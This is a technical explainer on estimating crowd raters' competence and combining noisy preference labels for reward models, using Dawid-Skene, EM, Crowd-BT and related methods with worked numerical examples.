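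| Pair | Agreement | Average product |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 74% | 0.48 |
| Ana and Cara | 66% | 0.32 |
| Ben and Cara | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying Ana's two products and dividing by the third cancels Ben and Cara, leaving the square of Ana's advantage:

0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

Ana's advantage is therefore 0.8, and her competence is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. The same calculation gives squared advantages of 0.36 for Ben and 0.16 for Cara, so their advantages are 0.6 and 0.4, and their competences are 0.8 and 0.7.

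Two raters aren't enough to determine how competent each one is. Ana and Ben's 74% agreement fits competences of 90% and 80%, but 85% for both, or 98% and 74%, would fit about as well. The calculation of 83% competence from 72% agreement in the first section depended on assuming that everyone was equally competent. Adding a third rater who guesses doesn't help, because that rater's products with the others are zero.

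Agreement rates among three raters still can't show whether the crowd is usually right or usually wrong, the ambiguity described in the first section. Squaring a rater's advantage loses its sign, so competences of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates as 90%, 80% and 70%. Bonald and Combes rule out the usually wrong crowd by assuming that the raters' advantages have a positive sum. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2013) suggests justifying this kind of assumption by defining the correct answer as whatever most of the crowd would say.

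The method also needs many shared items. With 100 items judged by all three raters, the estimate of Ana's competence has a standard error of about eight percentage points. An answer key for those items would reduce it to three. Halving every rater's advantage multiplies the number of items needed by about 16, according to Bonald and Combes's formula. If coverage is sparse, with each rater judging a random 1% of 100,000 items, any two raters share only about ten.

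### How much each vote should count

Once the developer has the competences, Bayes' theorem says how to combine the votes. A vote for the first response from a rater with competence p is p/(1 − p) times as likely if the first response is better as it is if the second is better. Because the raters err independently, these ratios multiply, and their logarithms add. The most accurate rule is therefore to give each rater a weight of

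w = ln(p / (1 − p))

and choose the response with more total weight behind it. Bonald and Combes credit this rule to two pairs of researchers in the early 1980s, Nitzan and Paroush, and Shapley and Grofman.

A rater who guesses gets a weight of zero. A rater who is right 60% of the time gets a weight of 0.41, and one who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20. A rater who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts as evidence for the other response.

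Suppose one rater who is right 90% of the time votes against three who are each right 60% of the time. The lone rater's vote has a weight of 2.20 and the other three have a combined weight of 1.22, so the rule picks the lone rater's answer. The odds that this answer is right are 9 to 1.5³, or a 73% chance. Six 60% raters would all have to vote the other way to overrule the 90% rater.

On a panel of these four people, the rule always follows the 90% rater and is right 90% of the time. A majority vote, with a coin toss for ties, is right only 76% of the time. Recognizing the good rater helps a lot here, since a majority vote among raters with 60% competence would need about 40 of them on each item to be right as often.

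Weights can also make no difference. Ben and Cara's combined weight is 2.23, just above Ana's 2.20, so the weighted rule gives the same verdicts as a simple majority of the three. Both rules are right 90.2% of the time, barely better than Ana alone. Khetan and colleagues report that practitioners rarely collect more than three to five labels per item, and that critics of EM consider its gains over majority voting too small to matter with so few labels. The gains are largest when a crowd mixes very good raters with very poor ones.

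### The model learns about raters, not about items

A Dawid-Skene model uses votes on other items only to estimate how much to trust each rater. If the developer already knew every rater's competence, an item's own votes would be the only evidence about its answer, however few there were. In a Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, a thousand comparisons involving invented facts help to judge the next such comparison.

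Karger and colleagues measure the quality of a crowd by q, the average of (2p − 1)² over its raters, where p is the probability that a rater is right. If everyone is right 90% of the time, q is 0.64, and if everyone is right 60% of the time, it is only 0.04. The rater's advantage over chance, a = 2p − 1, is squared because it affects both the weight of the rater's vote and how often that vote is right. When a is small, the vote has a weight of only about 2a and is right only slightly more often than it is wrong, so on average it moves the total toward the correct answer by about 2a².

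They proved that the number of labels *per item* must grow in proportion to

(1/q) · log(1/error).

Their algorithm achieves this growth rate, and no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor for the worst crowd of a given quality. The number of items doesn't appear in the formula, so a developer can't compensate for too few labels per item by labeling more items. The bounds are loose in practice. For q = 0.3 and an error rate of 1%, about 7 labels per item are necessary and about 565 are sufficient.

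The proof of the lower limit is short and gives a more useful figure. Imagine a crowd in which a fraction q of raters, the "hammers", are always right and the rest, the "spammers", guess. Then imagine an oracle that knows which raters are which. The oracle gets an item right whenever at least one hammer judged it. If all ℓ labels came from spammers, which happens with probability (1 − q)^ℓ, the oracle can only toss a coin. Its error rate is therefore

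½ (1 − q)^ℓ.

The table below applies this to a crowd with 30% hammers and compares the oracle with a simple majority vote, again with a coin toss for ties.

| Labels per item | Majority vote | Oracle that knows every rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% right | 65% right |
| 2 | 65% | 76% |
| 3 | 72% | 83% |
| 5 | 76% | 92% |
| 11 | 85% | 99% |

Majority voting would need about 55 labels to get 99% right. Knowing how reliable each rater is therefore reduces the number of labels needed in this crowd by about four fifths, but can't reduce it to one. This knowledge makes no difference in the first row.

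The oracle already knows the raters' competences, so a better way of learning them would not help it. Karger and colleagues point out that this includes mixing test questions with known answers in among the real ones. Such questions can reduce the constant factor but not the growth rate. A qualifying test can do more because it changes who is in the crowd and so raises q.

The analysis also covers a developer who collects labels in stages and sends extra ones to doubtful items. For the worst crowd, this doesn't change the growth rate either, as long as raters come and go and the developer can't call back the good ones. A company with its own trained workforce can call back its best raters and give them more of the work, so the result is too pessimistic for it in that respect. Each item with one label is then only as reliable as one of those raters.

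Karger and colleagues tried their algorithm on a task that resembles a preference comparison. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk judged which of two colors was closer to a third. The reference labels came from a standard formula for perceived color distance. In a first test, 210 people judged each of ten items, and the majority matched the formula on all ten. A large panel therefore seems to be right on this task, although ten items is a small sample.

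In the second test, 28 workers judged 50 items each, and the researchers discarded labels at random to simulate smaller panels. They estimated q at about 0.175. Their algorithm began to beat a simple majority at around eight labels per item, more than most preference datasets have. With only 50 items, the algorithm had little evidence about each worker.

The model's guarantees also call for caution because it assumes that all items are equally difficult. *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) studies a version in which some items are ambiguous, so even a perfect rater sometimes misreads them. Suppose half the items are clear and a perfect rater would misread each of the others 25% of the time. Reaching the same accuracy as when all items are clear then takes about 2.5 times as many labels if the developer finds the ambiguous items and gives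 them extra labels, and roughly four times as many if every item gets the same number. A plain Dawid-Skene model fitted to such data can also underestimate raters who happened to get more of the ambiguous items, because it attributes their mistakes to the raters themselves.

### One label per item

When every item has a single label, no two raters judge the same item, so there are no agreement rates to calculate. The EM algorithm still produces an answer. With only one vote per item, the majority vote in step 1 is that rater's label, so every label is treated as correct. Step 2 therefore gives every rater a perfect record. Step 3 uses these records to mark every label as certainly right, and nothing changes after that. Khetan and colleagues write that EM "estimates that all the workers are perfect."

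This perfect score comes entirely from the starting point. In the symmetric model with balanced answers, a rater with competence p votes for the first response with probability

½p + ½(1 − p) = ½,

whatever p is. An expert and a guesser produce equally probable records, and no algorithm can tell them apart from those records alone. A Bayesian version of the model does no better. Pullin and colleagues' software starts, by default, from a weak assumption that raters are right about 60% of the time. With singly labeled, balanced data, a symmetric model that started from 60% would still be at 60% after a million labels.

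A developer can detect a rater's position bias even when each comparison has only one label. If the developer shuffles the order of the responses and a rater still picks the first one 70% of the time, that rater can be right at most 80% of the time, even if all their mistakes come from favoring the first response. But a rater who picks each position half the time could be right anywhere from 0 to 100% of the time.

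Suppose the developer learns every rater's competence anyway, perhaps from an earlier project. A label has a 70% chance of being right if Cara was the only person who judged the item, and a 90% chance if Ana was. The developer now knows which labels to trust more, but as long as every rater is better than chance, the best guess for every item is still the label it already had. Accuracy therefore doesn't change, and in the terms of the previous section, each item has an effective panel size of one.

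This situation is also common outside preference data. *AnesTRACE* (2026), a test of AI models on decisions made by anesthesiologists during surgery, used human ratings to check its automated evaluators. Three anesthesiologists divided up 217 model responses, with one annotation per response. Because no two of them rated the same response, their agreement with each other can't be measured and compared with the evaluators' agreement with them. Dawid and Skene's method needs overlapping ratings, which their data had because the anaesthetists judged the same 45 patients.

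Khetan and colleagues deal with the lack of overlap by using a classifier's predictions in place of the missing second label. But the classifier needs the content of the items, which a Dawid-Skene model doesn't use. A later section explains the method.

### What a little overlap makes possible

A developer can estimate competence even if each item has only two labels. Ana and Ben can both label one set of items, Ben and Cara another, and Ana and Cara a third, and the calculation above works just as well.

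*Gradient Descent for Sparse Rank-One Matrix Completion for Crowd-Sourced Aggregation* (Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2019) gives the exact conditions under which the overlap between raters is enough to recover their competences. The overlap can be drawn as a network, with a dot for each rater and a line between any two who have judged many of the same items. If the network is connected, the competences are recoverable if and only if it contains a loop with an odd number of lines, such as a triangle. As before, the developer also has to assume that the crowd is right more often than wrong. If the network is in several separate pieces, each piece needs an odd loop.

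One triangle is enough for a connected network because it reveals the competence of three raters, which can then be used to calculate the competence of the raters they share items with, and so on through the network. If Dev shares items only with Ana, dividing their average product by Ana's advantage gives Dev's. A crowd of 100 raters has 4,950 possible pairs, but an earlier version of *Crowdsourcing with Sparsely Interacting Workers* (Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2017) noted that about 100 overlapping pairs can be enough. These results assume that each overlapping pair shares a great many items. With few shared items, the error grows at each step along a chain.

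Some natural designs fail the test. If a developer gives every item to one expert and one crowdworker, every line in the network joins an expert to a crowdworker, so any loop has an even number of lines. If the experts are right 90% of the time and the crowdworkers 70%, every pair agrees on 66% of items. They would agree just as often if the two accuracies were swapped, so no amount of data collected this way can show which group is better.

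If some experts judged the same items, their rate of agreement would show whether they are the better group, provided their errors are independent. They would agree 82% of the time if they are the better group and 58% if they are the worse one. MultiPref has the necessary overlap, with two experts and two crowdworkers judging every item.

Learning the raters' competence doesn't require much work from each of them either. Karger and colleagues found a threshold for when their method can beat majority voting. With ℓ labels per item and r items per rater, it is

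(ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² > 1.

With one label per item, the left side is zero however many items each rater judges, so the threshold can't be met. With two labels it becomes feasible, since at the Mechanical Turk crowd's q of 0.175 each rater has to judge at least 34 items, a modest number for paid annotators. The threshold comes from an analysis of very large datasets with labels assigned at random, and the 50-item experiment above needed more labels than the threshold implies.

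The second label does less to improve the answers themselves. When two raters disagree, the best rule is to follow the more competent one, and when they agree there is nothing to decide, so the pair is right as often as its better member. Ana and Cara together are right 90% of the time, the same as Ana alone. But the developer gets a better idea of which items are doubtful, because their shared answer is right 95% of the time when they agree, while Ana's is right 79% of the time when they don't. At least three labels are needed before the other raters can outvote the best one.

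A developer might therefore label most items once and have raters overlap on a small share, much as Stiennon and colleagues did with their shared pool. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara split a dataset equally, so single labels are right 80% of the time on average, and all three judge a random 15% of the items. With enough items, the developer can estimate each rater's competence almost exactly from the overlap. Accuracy rises to 90% on the shared items but stays at 80% on the other 85% of items, so overall accuracy is 81.5%.

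## Learning rewards and rater competence together

A Dawid-Skene model can't assess raters when each item has only one label, but adding a reward model makes this possible. The reward model learns from all the raters' labels and predicts an answer for every item, so the developer can compare each rater's labels with its predictions as if a second rater had labeled the same items.

Suppose a reward model picks the better response on 95% of items, and its mistakes are unrelated to the raters' mistakes. Ana, who is right 90% of the time, will agree with it on 86% of her items (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). Cara, who is right 70% of the time, will agree with it on 68%. Treating the model's predictions as the correct answers slightly underestimates both raters' accuracy but ranks them in the right order.

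The check fails if the predictions just repeat the labels. If a network has memorized its training data, its predictions match every label, so all the raters look perfect, as they did under plain EM. Each item therefore needs low leverage, in the sense used for Bradley-Terry models, meaning that its prediction depends mainly on other people's labels.

When a model pools labels across similar items, knowing how competent the raters are can change verdicts, which it couldn't do when each item was judged separately. Suppose eleven items, each labeled once, all compare a faithful summary with one that contains an invented fact. A model with the right features can treat their labels as eleven votes on one question. In the earlier crowd with 30% hammers, knowing who the hammers are raises the accuracy of the combined verdict from 85% to 99%. With 100 such items, though, a simple majority is already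 right 99.9% of the time. Competence estimates should therefore help most when raters differ greatly and the model has few comparable items to pool.

### Khetan's algorithm, round by round

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar developed this idea for classifiers, which sort examples such as photographs into categories. With one label per example, their algorithm, Model Bootstrapped EM, works as follows:

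1. Treat every label as correct and train a classifier on the labels.
2. Use the classifier to predict a category for every training example.
3. Treat these predictions as the correct answers, and estimate each rater's confusion matrix by counting.
4. Use Bayes' theorem to work out how probable each category is for each example, given the label and the record of the rater who gave it.
5. Train the classifier again, counting each possible category in proportion to its probability.

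Steps 2 to 5 can repeat, but Khetan and colleagues found that training the classifier twice was enough for large improvements. If examples have several labels, step 1 starts from the share of votes for each category, and step 4 combines the evidence from all the raters.

With two equally common categories, each of Cara's labels enters the second round of training as

0.7 × (loss if her answer is correct) + 0.3 × (loss if the other answer is correct).

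If the loss simply counts mistakes, the two parts largely cancel, and her label has a net weight of 0.4, which is her advantage. Ana's labels have a weight of 0.8, and a guesser's have a weight of 0.

Step 4 doesn't use the classifier's prediction for the example itself, so it doesn't overturn any label from a rater who is better than chance. The correction happens in step 5, when the classifier learns from many labels at once and may contradict some of them. The developer then uses the classifier's predictions in place of the labels.

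### When labeling once is best

Khetan and colleagues also proved a limit on the classifier's error after two rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, it exceeds the lowest error possible for a classifier of that type by no more than

C · √r / (1 − 2β) · (√(V/N) + √(log(1/δ)/N)).

N is the total number of labels, r is the number of labels per example, V measures how flexible the type of classifier is, and C is a constant. The quantity β measures how misleading the labels still are after weighting. If every rater errs at the same rate ρ, β is at most 2ρ(1 − ρ) with plenty of data and one label per example.

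The proof makes several assumptions:

- The two categories are equally common, and the algorithm knows this.
- Raters receive examples at random, and their error rates depend only on the correct category.
- Some classifier of the chosen type has an error rate of at most 25%, and training finds the best fit to the weighted labels.
- Each step uses fresh data, which rules out the memorization problem.
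- The dataset is very large. For 100 raters and δ = 5%, the stated minimum is about 4.8 million labels.

With a fixed budget of N labels, the number of labels per example, r, affects only the factor √r / (1 − 2β), where lower is better. Increasing r makes β smaller but leaves fewer examples to learn from. The table gives the factor for equally competent raters.

| Each rater is right | 1 label per example | 2 labels | 3 labels | 5 labels |
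|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 1.56 | 1.81 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 82.5% | 2.37 | 2.38 | 2.38 | 2.59 |
| 70% | 6.25 | 5.13 | 4.67 | 4.34 |

Khetan and colleagues conclude that labeling each example once is optimal when raters are right at least 82.5% of the time. The earlier estimate for Stiennon and colleagues' raters, 83%, is just above this threshold.

The threshold comes from comparing upper limits on the error, so the point at which single labels actually do better could be higher or lower. The calculation also assumes that additional unlabeled examples are free. It gives every rater the same competence, so all labels get equal weight in the second round and estimating competence adds nothing. The result therefore mostly shows the value of pooling across items.

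### Tests on image classifiers

The experiments, published in 2017, used image classifiers of that period. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, Khetan and colleagues simulated 100 raters and gave each of the 50,000 training images one label, or about 500 labels per rater. Some raters were hammers and the rest were spammers. The algorithm's error was close to that of a version that knew every rater's true confusion matrix, so it evidently estimated those matrices well from one label per image.

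They then fixed the total number of labels and made 20% of the raters hammers, so that only 28% of labels were correct. One label per image still gave the lowest error. When they instead kept all the images and added more labels to each, ordinary EM matched the algorithm. The algorithm's advantage was also smaller when each rater was reliable on some categories and guessed on others, because those confusion matrices are harder to estimate.

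A larger test on ImageNet used 1.2 million labels from 1,000 simulated raters, and single labeling again performed best. Each rater could mistake a category for only a few others, because about 1,200 labels per rater are too few to estimate a full confusion matrix for 1,000 categories.

The test with real raters used MS-COCO, a dataset in which people marked which of 80 kinds of object appeared in each photograph. Khetan and colleagues trained a classifier on 35,000 images, with about nine raters per image. The F1 score combines the share of objects reported by the classifier that are in the photograph with the share of objects in the photograph that it reports. A perfect score is 1.

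| Training labels | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.433 |
| Dawid-Skene model fitted by EM | 0.447 |
| Khetan and colleagues' algorithm | 0.451 |
| True labels | 0.512 |

Their algorithm closed about a quarter of the gap between majority voting and true labels, but the Dawid-Skene model alone achieved most of that improvement. With nine raters per image, the classifier's predictions add little. In a separate test with a budget of 35,000 labels, one label per image again gave the best results.

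Khetan and colleagues' algorithm did less well in a later comparison. In *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) simulated four very different raters on CIFAR-10, including one who systematically mixed up the names of the categories. On average, the raters' labels were right 45% of the time. With one label per image, ordinary training reached 36.0% accuracy and Khetan and colleagues' algorithm reached 56.0%. A method that estimated a single confusion matrix for the whole crowd, without using the raters' identities, did slightly better, at 59.9%. Tanno and colleagues noticed that an ordinary network quickly overfitted labels this noisy. This may explain the algorithm's weak result, since its first round relies on such a network to check the raters.

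Tanno and colleagues' own method, which trains the classifier and the confusion matrices at the same time instead of in alternating rounds, reached 77.7% accuracy. An accurate classifier with careless raters can fit the labels as well as a classifier that reproduces the raters' errors, with confusion matrices that show the raters as perfect. The method therefore adds a penalty that favors the lowest rater accuracy consistent with the labels. Tanno and colleagues prove that this recovers the true confusion matrices if the model fits the raters' labels exactly and the crowd's average confusion matrix favors the correct category over every other. Without the penalty, accuracy was still 76.3%, so most of the improvement came from training the classifier and the matrices together.

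### Two formulas for a rater's competence

Comparisons need a slightly different model, because some pairs are harder to judge than others. Xi Chen and colleagues introduced Crowd-BT in 2013 by adding a competence parameter to the Bradley-Terry formula. Let Δ be the first response's lead in score. Rater j then prefers the first response with probability

ηⱼ σ(Δ) + (1 − ηⱼ) σ(−Δ).

Rater j follows the shared scores with probability ηⱼ and reverses them otherwise. A value of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, ½ means the rater is guessing, and a value below ½ describes an *adversary*, who tends to choose the worse response.

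Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, instead multiply the score difference by a rater parameter, giving

σ(βⱼ Δ).

Here 1 describes an ideal rater, 0 a guesser, and a negative number an adversary. The two formulas describe different kinds of incompetence, as a rater with η = 0.8 and one with β = 0.5 illustrate:

| Lead in score | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, η = 0.8 | Rater-scaled, β = 0.5 |
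|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 73% | 64% | 62% |
| 2 points | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 4 points | 98% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 points | 99.8% | 80% | 95% |

The Crowd-BT rater gets about one item in five wrong however obvious the answer is, like someone who isn't always paying attention. The rater-scaled formula describes someone who struggles with subtle differences but notices large ones.

This also affects how much a mistaken choice can distort the scores. If a rater picks a response that scores six points lower than the other, the loss is 6.0 under the ordinary model, 3.0 under the rater-scaled one and only 1.6 under Crowd-BT, which treats the choice as most likely careless.

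*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) models a rater who makes an informed judgment with probability q and otherwise guesses at random. Its formula, qσ(Δ) + (1 − q)/2, equals Crowd-BT's with η = (1 + q)/2. The model covers raters from random guessers to ideal raters but excludes adversaries.

All these models give each rater one competence score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, points out that this score is the same in every context. A programmer who judges code well and medical advice badly gets a score in between, which is too low for code and too high for medical advice.

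### Why the scale is ambiguous

Suppose Ana and Cara judge different items, each pairing a faithful summary with one that invents a fact. Ana prefers the faithful summary 90% of the time and Cara 70%. Under the rater-scaled formula, Ana's β times the score gap must be ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and Cara's β times the same gap must be 0.85, so Ana's β is 2.6 times Cara's. This comparison relies on a feature common to both raters' items, whereas a Dawid-Skene model needs shared items.

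The labels still can't determine the scores and competences uniquely. A score gap of 2.20, with β = 1 for Ana and 0.39 for Cara, fits exactly as well as a gap of 4.40 with 0.5 and 0.19. Multiplying every score by a constant and dividing every β by it leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Shejole and colleagues choose one set of values by convention. After each round of fitting, they shift the scores to average zero, rescale them to a root mean square of one, and adjust the competences to match.

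A negative constant also leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it would rank the invented facts higher and turn both raters into adversaries. As with Dawid-Skene models, the developer has to assume something about the crowd to know whether higher scores mean better responses.

### Estimating both at once

Fitting the rater-scaled model is awkward because two sets of unknowns multiply each other inside a logistic function. Shejole and colleagues add a hidden variable for each comparison, chosen so that the quantity to maximize becomes quadratic in the scores or in the competences when the other set is fixed. Each update then has an exact solution. Their algorithm, BoRaEM, repeats these steps:

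1. For each comparison, multiply the rater's current β by the chosen option's lead in score to get t, and calculate κ = tanh(t/2) / (2t), or ¼ if t is zero.
2. Hold the scores fixed and set each rater's competence to β = Σd / (2 Σκd²), where d is the chosen option's lead and the sums cover all of that rater's comparisons.
3. Hold the competences fixed and solve a set of linear equations for the scores.
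4. Alternate between steps 2 and 3 until the values settle. Then rescale the scores and return to step 1.

In step 2, the sum of the leads is positive for a rater who usually chose the higher-scoring option, near zero for a guesser, and negative for an adversary. The software also pulls every β slightly toward zero, which mainly affects raters with few comparisons.

BoRaEM is a form of EM, so it too can settle on a fit that isn't the best overall. Shejole and colleagues prove a theorem about the quality of each update, but it requires the number of comparisons to grow with the number of raters times the number of options. For their dataset of faces, described below, that product is about 37 million, while the dataset has 250,249 comparisons. The theorem therefore probably provides little information about how the algorithm performs there.

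### Large gains with spammers, small gains with real crowds

The first tests used simulated raters. In one, 500 raters compared 100 options, with competences spread evenly between −1 and 1. This made adversaries as common as helpful raters, so unweighted labels contained almost no information. Ordinary Bradley-Terry did badly no matter how many comparisons it had, while BoRaEM and Crowd-BT did well.

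Without adversaries, competence models did better when comparisons were plentiful but slightly worse when comparisons were scarce, because these models have more parameters to estimate. The smallest simulation had 2,000 comparisons, or only four per rater.

Shejole and colleagues then used two real datasets. In one, people judged which of two faces was older, and in the other, which of two passages was harder to read. The reference labels were the actual ages of the people pictured and the passages' standard reading levels.

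| | Faces | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Options compared | 9,150 | 472 |
| Raters | 4,091 | 624 |
| Comparisons | 250,249 | 11,763 |
| Average comparisons per option | 55 | 50 |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry accuracy | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT accuracy | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| BoRaEM accuracy | 79.21% | 69.59% |

Modeling competence added 0.2 percentage points on faces and up to two points on passages. The face dataset's creators had already removed raters who failed on pairs with large age gaps, and 55 comparisons per face average out many of the remaining errors. Weighting raters also can't correct the score of a face that nearly everyone thinks looks older than it is. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers until they made up 44% of the crowd, ordinary Bradley-Terry deteriorated sharply, while the competence models deteriorated much less.

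Aczel and colleagues found a similar pattern in a ranking of 28 image-compression models. They repeatedly resampled the raters and checked how often each method found the top entry on an official leaderboard. With all raters included, their model found it 99% of the time, compared with 85% for Crowd-BT and 75% for a Bradley-Terry model without competence. With only raters who had passed vision and display checks, all three methods found it at least 97% of the time. Agreement with the full leaderboard was almost identical for all three methods, even with the unscreened raters included. A company that sells rater-quality evaluation funded the study and employed two of the three researchers, but this last finding does not serve its commercial interest.

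Modeling rater competence can also reduce accuracy. On a dataset of more than 100,000 chatbot comparisons, Crowd-BT identified the top chatbot in 83% of resamples, while a model that ignored rater competence did so in 97%. Aczel and colleagues' model reached 98.5% with essentially the same formula as Crowd-BT, so the difference between the two probably comes from how the software fits the parameters. Their model improved on ordinary Bradley-Terry only with several raters and many comparisons from each.

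In all these datasets, each face, passage or model appears in many comparisons, so the software can give each one its own score. With typical reward-model data, a rater-competence model has to compute scores from features instead, as an ordinary reward model does.

### Raters who share features but no items

In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) combine the rater-scaled formula with a neural-network reward model and give each rater a separate set of comparisons. They developed the method for simulated robots, and all their raters are simulated too.

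In one test, three reliable raters and one adversary judged different pairs of artificial trajectories. When training started with equal scores for everything, the reward model ranked the trajectories in the correct direction in all 200 runs. When it started with large random scores, it did so in only 36% of runs. Equal scores let the majority of raters set the initial direction, whereas random scores may already favor the adversary. With three adversaries and one reliable rater, the equal start produced a reversed ranking every time.

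Hosseini and colleagues prove that the labels determine the scores and competences, apart from scale and sign, if the comparisons form a connected graph and raters overlap on some of them. For raters with no comparisons in common, they observe only that everyone's labels train the same network. They call this "an optimization mechanism, not an identifiability result."

In the simpler example of Ana and Cara, the link is exact because both judged invented facts. If Ana had judged only poems and Cara only code, and the two kinds of item shared no relevant features, their labels would not show who was more competent. Ana's high consistency could just mean the poems differed more in quality. A developer who wants to compare raters should therefore give them similar mixtures of items, even if no two raters judge the same item.

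### Tests on language models

The closest tests on language models use *direct preference optimization* (DPO) or its variants, which train on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, the language model serves as its own reward model, scoring a response by how much more probable training has made it.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the Crowd-BT formula with these scores. If the language model currently gives the chosen response a probability p of being better, the probability that rater j's label is correct is

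pηⱼ / (pηⱼ + (1 − p)(1 − ηⱼ)).

Training counts the label for the chosen response with this weight and against it with one minus this weight. Each rater's η then moves toward the average weight of their labels. Unlike Khetan and colleagues' algorithm, this method can overrule a label directly. Ana's label counts mainly against her choice once the model gives that choice less than a 10% chance, and Cara's does below 30%. Training could therefore reinforce the mistakes of a model that starts out badly wrong, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. Their proof that the method recovers the raters' true reliability assumes that the model's preference probabilities are already correct.

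They tested the method on MultiPref with a separate η for each of its 227 raters. Another language model then compared the trained models' answers with a reference model's. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for a model based on Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for one based on Mistral-7B.

These gains may have little to do with distinguishing between raters. On another dataset that had no rater identities, Cao and colleagues treated all labels as coming from one person. The Mistral model's win rate still rose from 28.5% to 35.5%, a larger gain than on MultiPref. Allowing for some wrong labels apparently helped by itself. The size of the gain also depended on tuning, since starting η at 0.75 or 0.99 instead of 0.9 reduced the win rate to about 31%.

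Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, keep the two kinds of pooling separate. They fit a Dawid-Skene model to repeated labels, allowing ties as a third answer, and then train a language model on the inferred preferences, giving more weight to items on which reliable raters agree. On MultiPref, this raised the win rate of a Llama-3-8B model trained with DPO from 35.6% to 38.3%. With SimPO, a variant of DPO, the win rate of a model based on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 73.1% to 80.1%.

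In the Llama test, nearly all the gain disappeared without the Dawid-Skene step. But that step also marked 29% of MultiPref items as ties, versus 12% under simple aggregation, and the researchers dropped ties from training. The gain could therefore come from better labels, from the removal of doubtful items, or from both. Dropping the items on which raters reported the least confidence gave a smaller gain, to 36.1%.

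Huang and colleagues also report gains on HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its raters. They treated the first label listed for every item as one person's, the second as another's, and so on. If the labels in one position came from different people, those gains can't come from measuring individual competence.

Win rates don't show whether either method recovered the verdicts a jury would have reached. MultiPref would allow a more direct test. Researchers could keep one random label per item, train reward models with and without rater parameters, and compare their predictions with the other three labels. Each rater would then have only 46 labels on average. Even with a perfect answer key, an estimate of 80% competence from 46 labels has a standard error of about six percentage points, and a reward model's predictions are much less reliable than an answer key.

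## Idiosyncratic errors, where pooling works

Modeling each rater's competence added little in most of the real crowds above. One reason may be that an ordinary reward model already averages out many rater errors, because it learns from thousands of labels at once. If the errors are idiosyncratic, a model trained on one label per comparison can in principle be as accurate as a large jury.

### What the model needs

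Four conditions are together enough for jury-like accuracy:

- Independence: once the item is fixed, one rater's mistake has no bearing on another's, and the developer assigns raters to items at random.
- Competence: on every kind of item that the features can distinguish, the average rater is right more than half the time.
- Informative features: items with the same features have the same correct answer.
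- Enough data: the model's scores can represent the raters' vote shares, and there are enough comparable labels to show which side of one half each vote share is on.

The first two conditions resemble Condorcet's, although some raters can be worse than chance as long as raters are better than chance on average. The last two have no counterpart in a jury, whose members read the item itself. When every error is idiosyncratic, a large jury is right on every item, so a model must also be right on every item to match it.

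### Noise moves the vote share toward one half

Take all the items with a given set of features. Let t be the fraction on which the first response is better, and suppose raters err at rate e whichever response is better. A label favors the first response if that response is better and the rater is right, or if it is worse and the rater is wrong. The share of labels for the first response is therefore

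q = t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e = ½ + (1 − 2e)(t − ½).

Rater errors multiply t's distance from one half by the raters' advantage, 1 − 2e. When e is below one half, this factor is between 0 and 1, so q is closer to one half than t but on the same side. If the features determine the correct answer, t is either 0 or 1. Raters who are right 75% of the time then give the better response 75% of the labels, and a model that learns this share ranks the better response higher every time.

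The error rate can differ between the two answers if the features determine which answer is correct and both rates are below one half. Without such features, unequal error rates can make the model favor the answer that is usually worse. Suppose a model's only feature is which response is longer, and the longer one is better on 45% of items. Raters lean toward long responses, so they err on 10% of those items and 40% of the others. They therefore choose the longer response 62.5% of the time (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4), and a model trained on their labels always chooses it. The model is right on 45% of items, while a single label is right 73.5% of the time and a large panel would be right on every item.

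When the conditions hold, noise increases the amount of data the model needs but doesn't limit the accuracy it can eventually reach. The table shows roughly how many comparable labels a majority vote needs to be right 98% of the time.

| Raters are right | Comparable labels needed |
|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 3 |
| 75% | 13 |
| 60% | 101 |
| 55% | 420 |

A jury would cast all these votes on one item. A reward model can collect them from different items, so its effective panel size has to reach these numbers.

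### Order consistency

A reward model only has to put responses in the right order, not predict exact vote shares. Sun and colleagues call this goal *order consistency*. They assume that a label's chance of being correct rises with the true difference in score, from 50% for the closest pairs to as much as 100%. The developer can't observe the true order but can measure how often the model agrees with the labels, and a theorem connects this agreement to the true order.

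Suppose the model disagrees with a fraction c of the labels. The theorem involves two adjustable numbers, δ and ε, with δε = c and ε below 0.15. It guarantees that the model orders at least

1 − 4ε − δ − κ

of all pairs correctly, where κ is the share of pairs whose labels are less reliable than √(ε² + 1 − 3ε) + ε. The best choice of δ and ε turns this into 1 − 4√c − κ. If the model disagrees with 1% of labels, the guarantee is 60% minus the share of pairs whose labels are less than about 97% reliable. At 6.25% disagreement, nothing is left of it.

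This makes the theorem uninformative for most preference data. If raters err 25% of the time, even a perfect model disagrees with 25% of their labels. A simpler argument also gives a stronger result. The model can misorder a pair only if it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong, so its error rate is at most the sum of those two rates. If each rate is 1%, the model orders at least 98% of pairs correctly.

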